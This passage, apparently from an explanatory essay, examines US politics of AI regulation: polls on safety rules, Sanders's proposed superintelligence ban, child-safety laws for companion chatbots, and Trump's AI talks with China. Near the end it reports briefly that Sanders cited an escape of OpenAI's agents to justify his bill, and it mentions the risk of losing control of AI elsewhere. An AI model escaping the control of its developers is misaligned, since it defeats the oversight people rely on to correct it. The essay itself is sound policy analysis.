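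Supporters of the industry question their opponents' motives in the same way. Grogan cites a claim that 12 groups opposing data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors, but does not say that the donors were Chinese. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggests that Beijing is orchestrating a campaign against data centres through Sanders. Its evidence is the panel, which took place after Sanders proposed his ban. Many ordinary Americans also oppose data centres. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 65 percent opposed having a new one in their community.

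### What the public thinks

The public favors regulating AI much more than the debate in Washington suggests. Besides the Quinnipiac poll that Sanders cites, the table includes three surveys from Gallup, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (which studies American views on foreign policy), and the AI Policy Institute (which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules).

| Subject | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
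| Regulation | 74% say the government does too little to regulate AI | Quinnipiac, 2026 |
| Regulation or speed | About 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly | Gallup, 2025 |
| Caution or being first | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans prefer a careful approach | AI Policy Institute, 2024 |
| Staying ahead | About 80% say it matters that American AI is more advanced than other countries' | Gallup, 2025 |
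| Cooperation with China in general | 53% favour friendly cooperation, up from 40% in 2024 | Chicago Council, 2025 |

The two Gallup results show that many Americans want both a lead in AI and rules that might slow its development. They would disagree with the claim that the country must choose speed over safety. The AI Policy Institute's question was somewhat loaded because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so some people may have chosen caution because they fear China.

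None of these surveys included a question about working with China on AI. The Chicago Council's figure covers relations in general, and a person could support trade with China while opposing joint work on a sensitive technology. The Pew Research Center also found in 2025 that 77 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of China. It is unclear, then, whether most Americans would support an AI treaty with Beijing, and their answers would probably depend on whether pollsters mentioned inspections.

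Tegmark told the panel that 95 percent of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The figure probably comes from a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which he leads. Only 5 percent of respondents supported fast, unregulated development. A smaller but still large majority, 64 percent, wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.

If three-quarters of Americans already want more regulation, telling them that China regulates AI adds little support. The people who still need persuading are mostly in Congress and the White House, where fear of losing to China is strongest.

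### Arguments that have travelled further

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, told Fox News that Americans should ask questions about child safety, but not in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Tegmark used the same subject to attack the race argument, describing a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. He said it made no sense to keep such products legal because of China.

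American politicians proposed rules on AI companions much like China's before China published its draft in December 2025. That October, California passed a law that makes companion chatbots remind children to take a break at least every three hours and requires a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Earlier in 2025, Hawley had also proposed banning Americans from AI research with Chinese partners. His example is good evidence that an American can support a rule similar to China's while strongly opposing cooperation with China.

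Child safety rules have limits as a route to broader regulation. They may meet less resistance partly because a company can restrict its companion app without slowing work on its next frontier model. They also don't address the risk of losing control of AI systems.

Fear of China can support some kinds of oversight, such as national security testing. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese firms were stealing American AI secrets. He wanted security standards for frontier laboratories and proper funding for CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner essay. After Mythos appeared, Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. Bessent said the aim was to get "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful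 Models*.

This argument appeals to officials because it presents testing as a way to protect the country from its enemies. It works less well for dangers that don't come from a foreign enemy, such as losing control of AI.

**Trump's talks with Xi.** Bessent announced the AI talks with China 15 days after the Sanders panel and said they were possible "because we are in the lead", according to Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). The talks do not clearly contradict his earlier objection to foreigners advising Americans on their own rules, because in formal talks each government bargains for its own side. He also continued to describe AI as a race, and in June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

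Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, makes a similar case to conservative audiences. He told Axios that China is an adversary and that the United States must negotiate from "a position of strength". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also combines fear of AI with hostility to Beijing. Wright notes that Bannon's podcast sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP". Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes Bannon as an influential voice on the danger of AI, but calls Sanders the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation. Praising China's rules could drive away allies like Bannon, though nobody has tested this.

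Sanders has since relied more on Trump's diplomacy. On 11 May he welcomed the planned talks, compared them with those between Reagan and Gorbachev, and asked for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). By September he was appealing to Trump as a "great deal maker" (Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*, 2026). That month he also announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent it. He mainly cited the escape of OpenAI's agents and AI companies' own warnings to justify the bill (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*).

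Trump's talks may have been acceptable in Washington partly because they required so little of American companies. If Trump proposed a joint limit on frontier training, the reaction would help show whether Sanders's critics objected to his choice of guests or to any agreement with China that slowed American AI.
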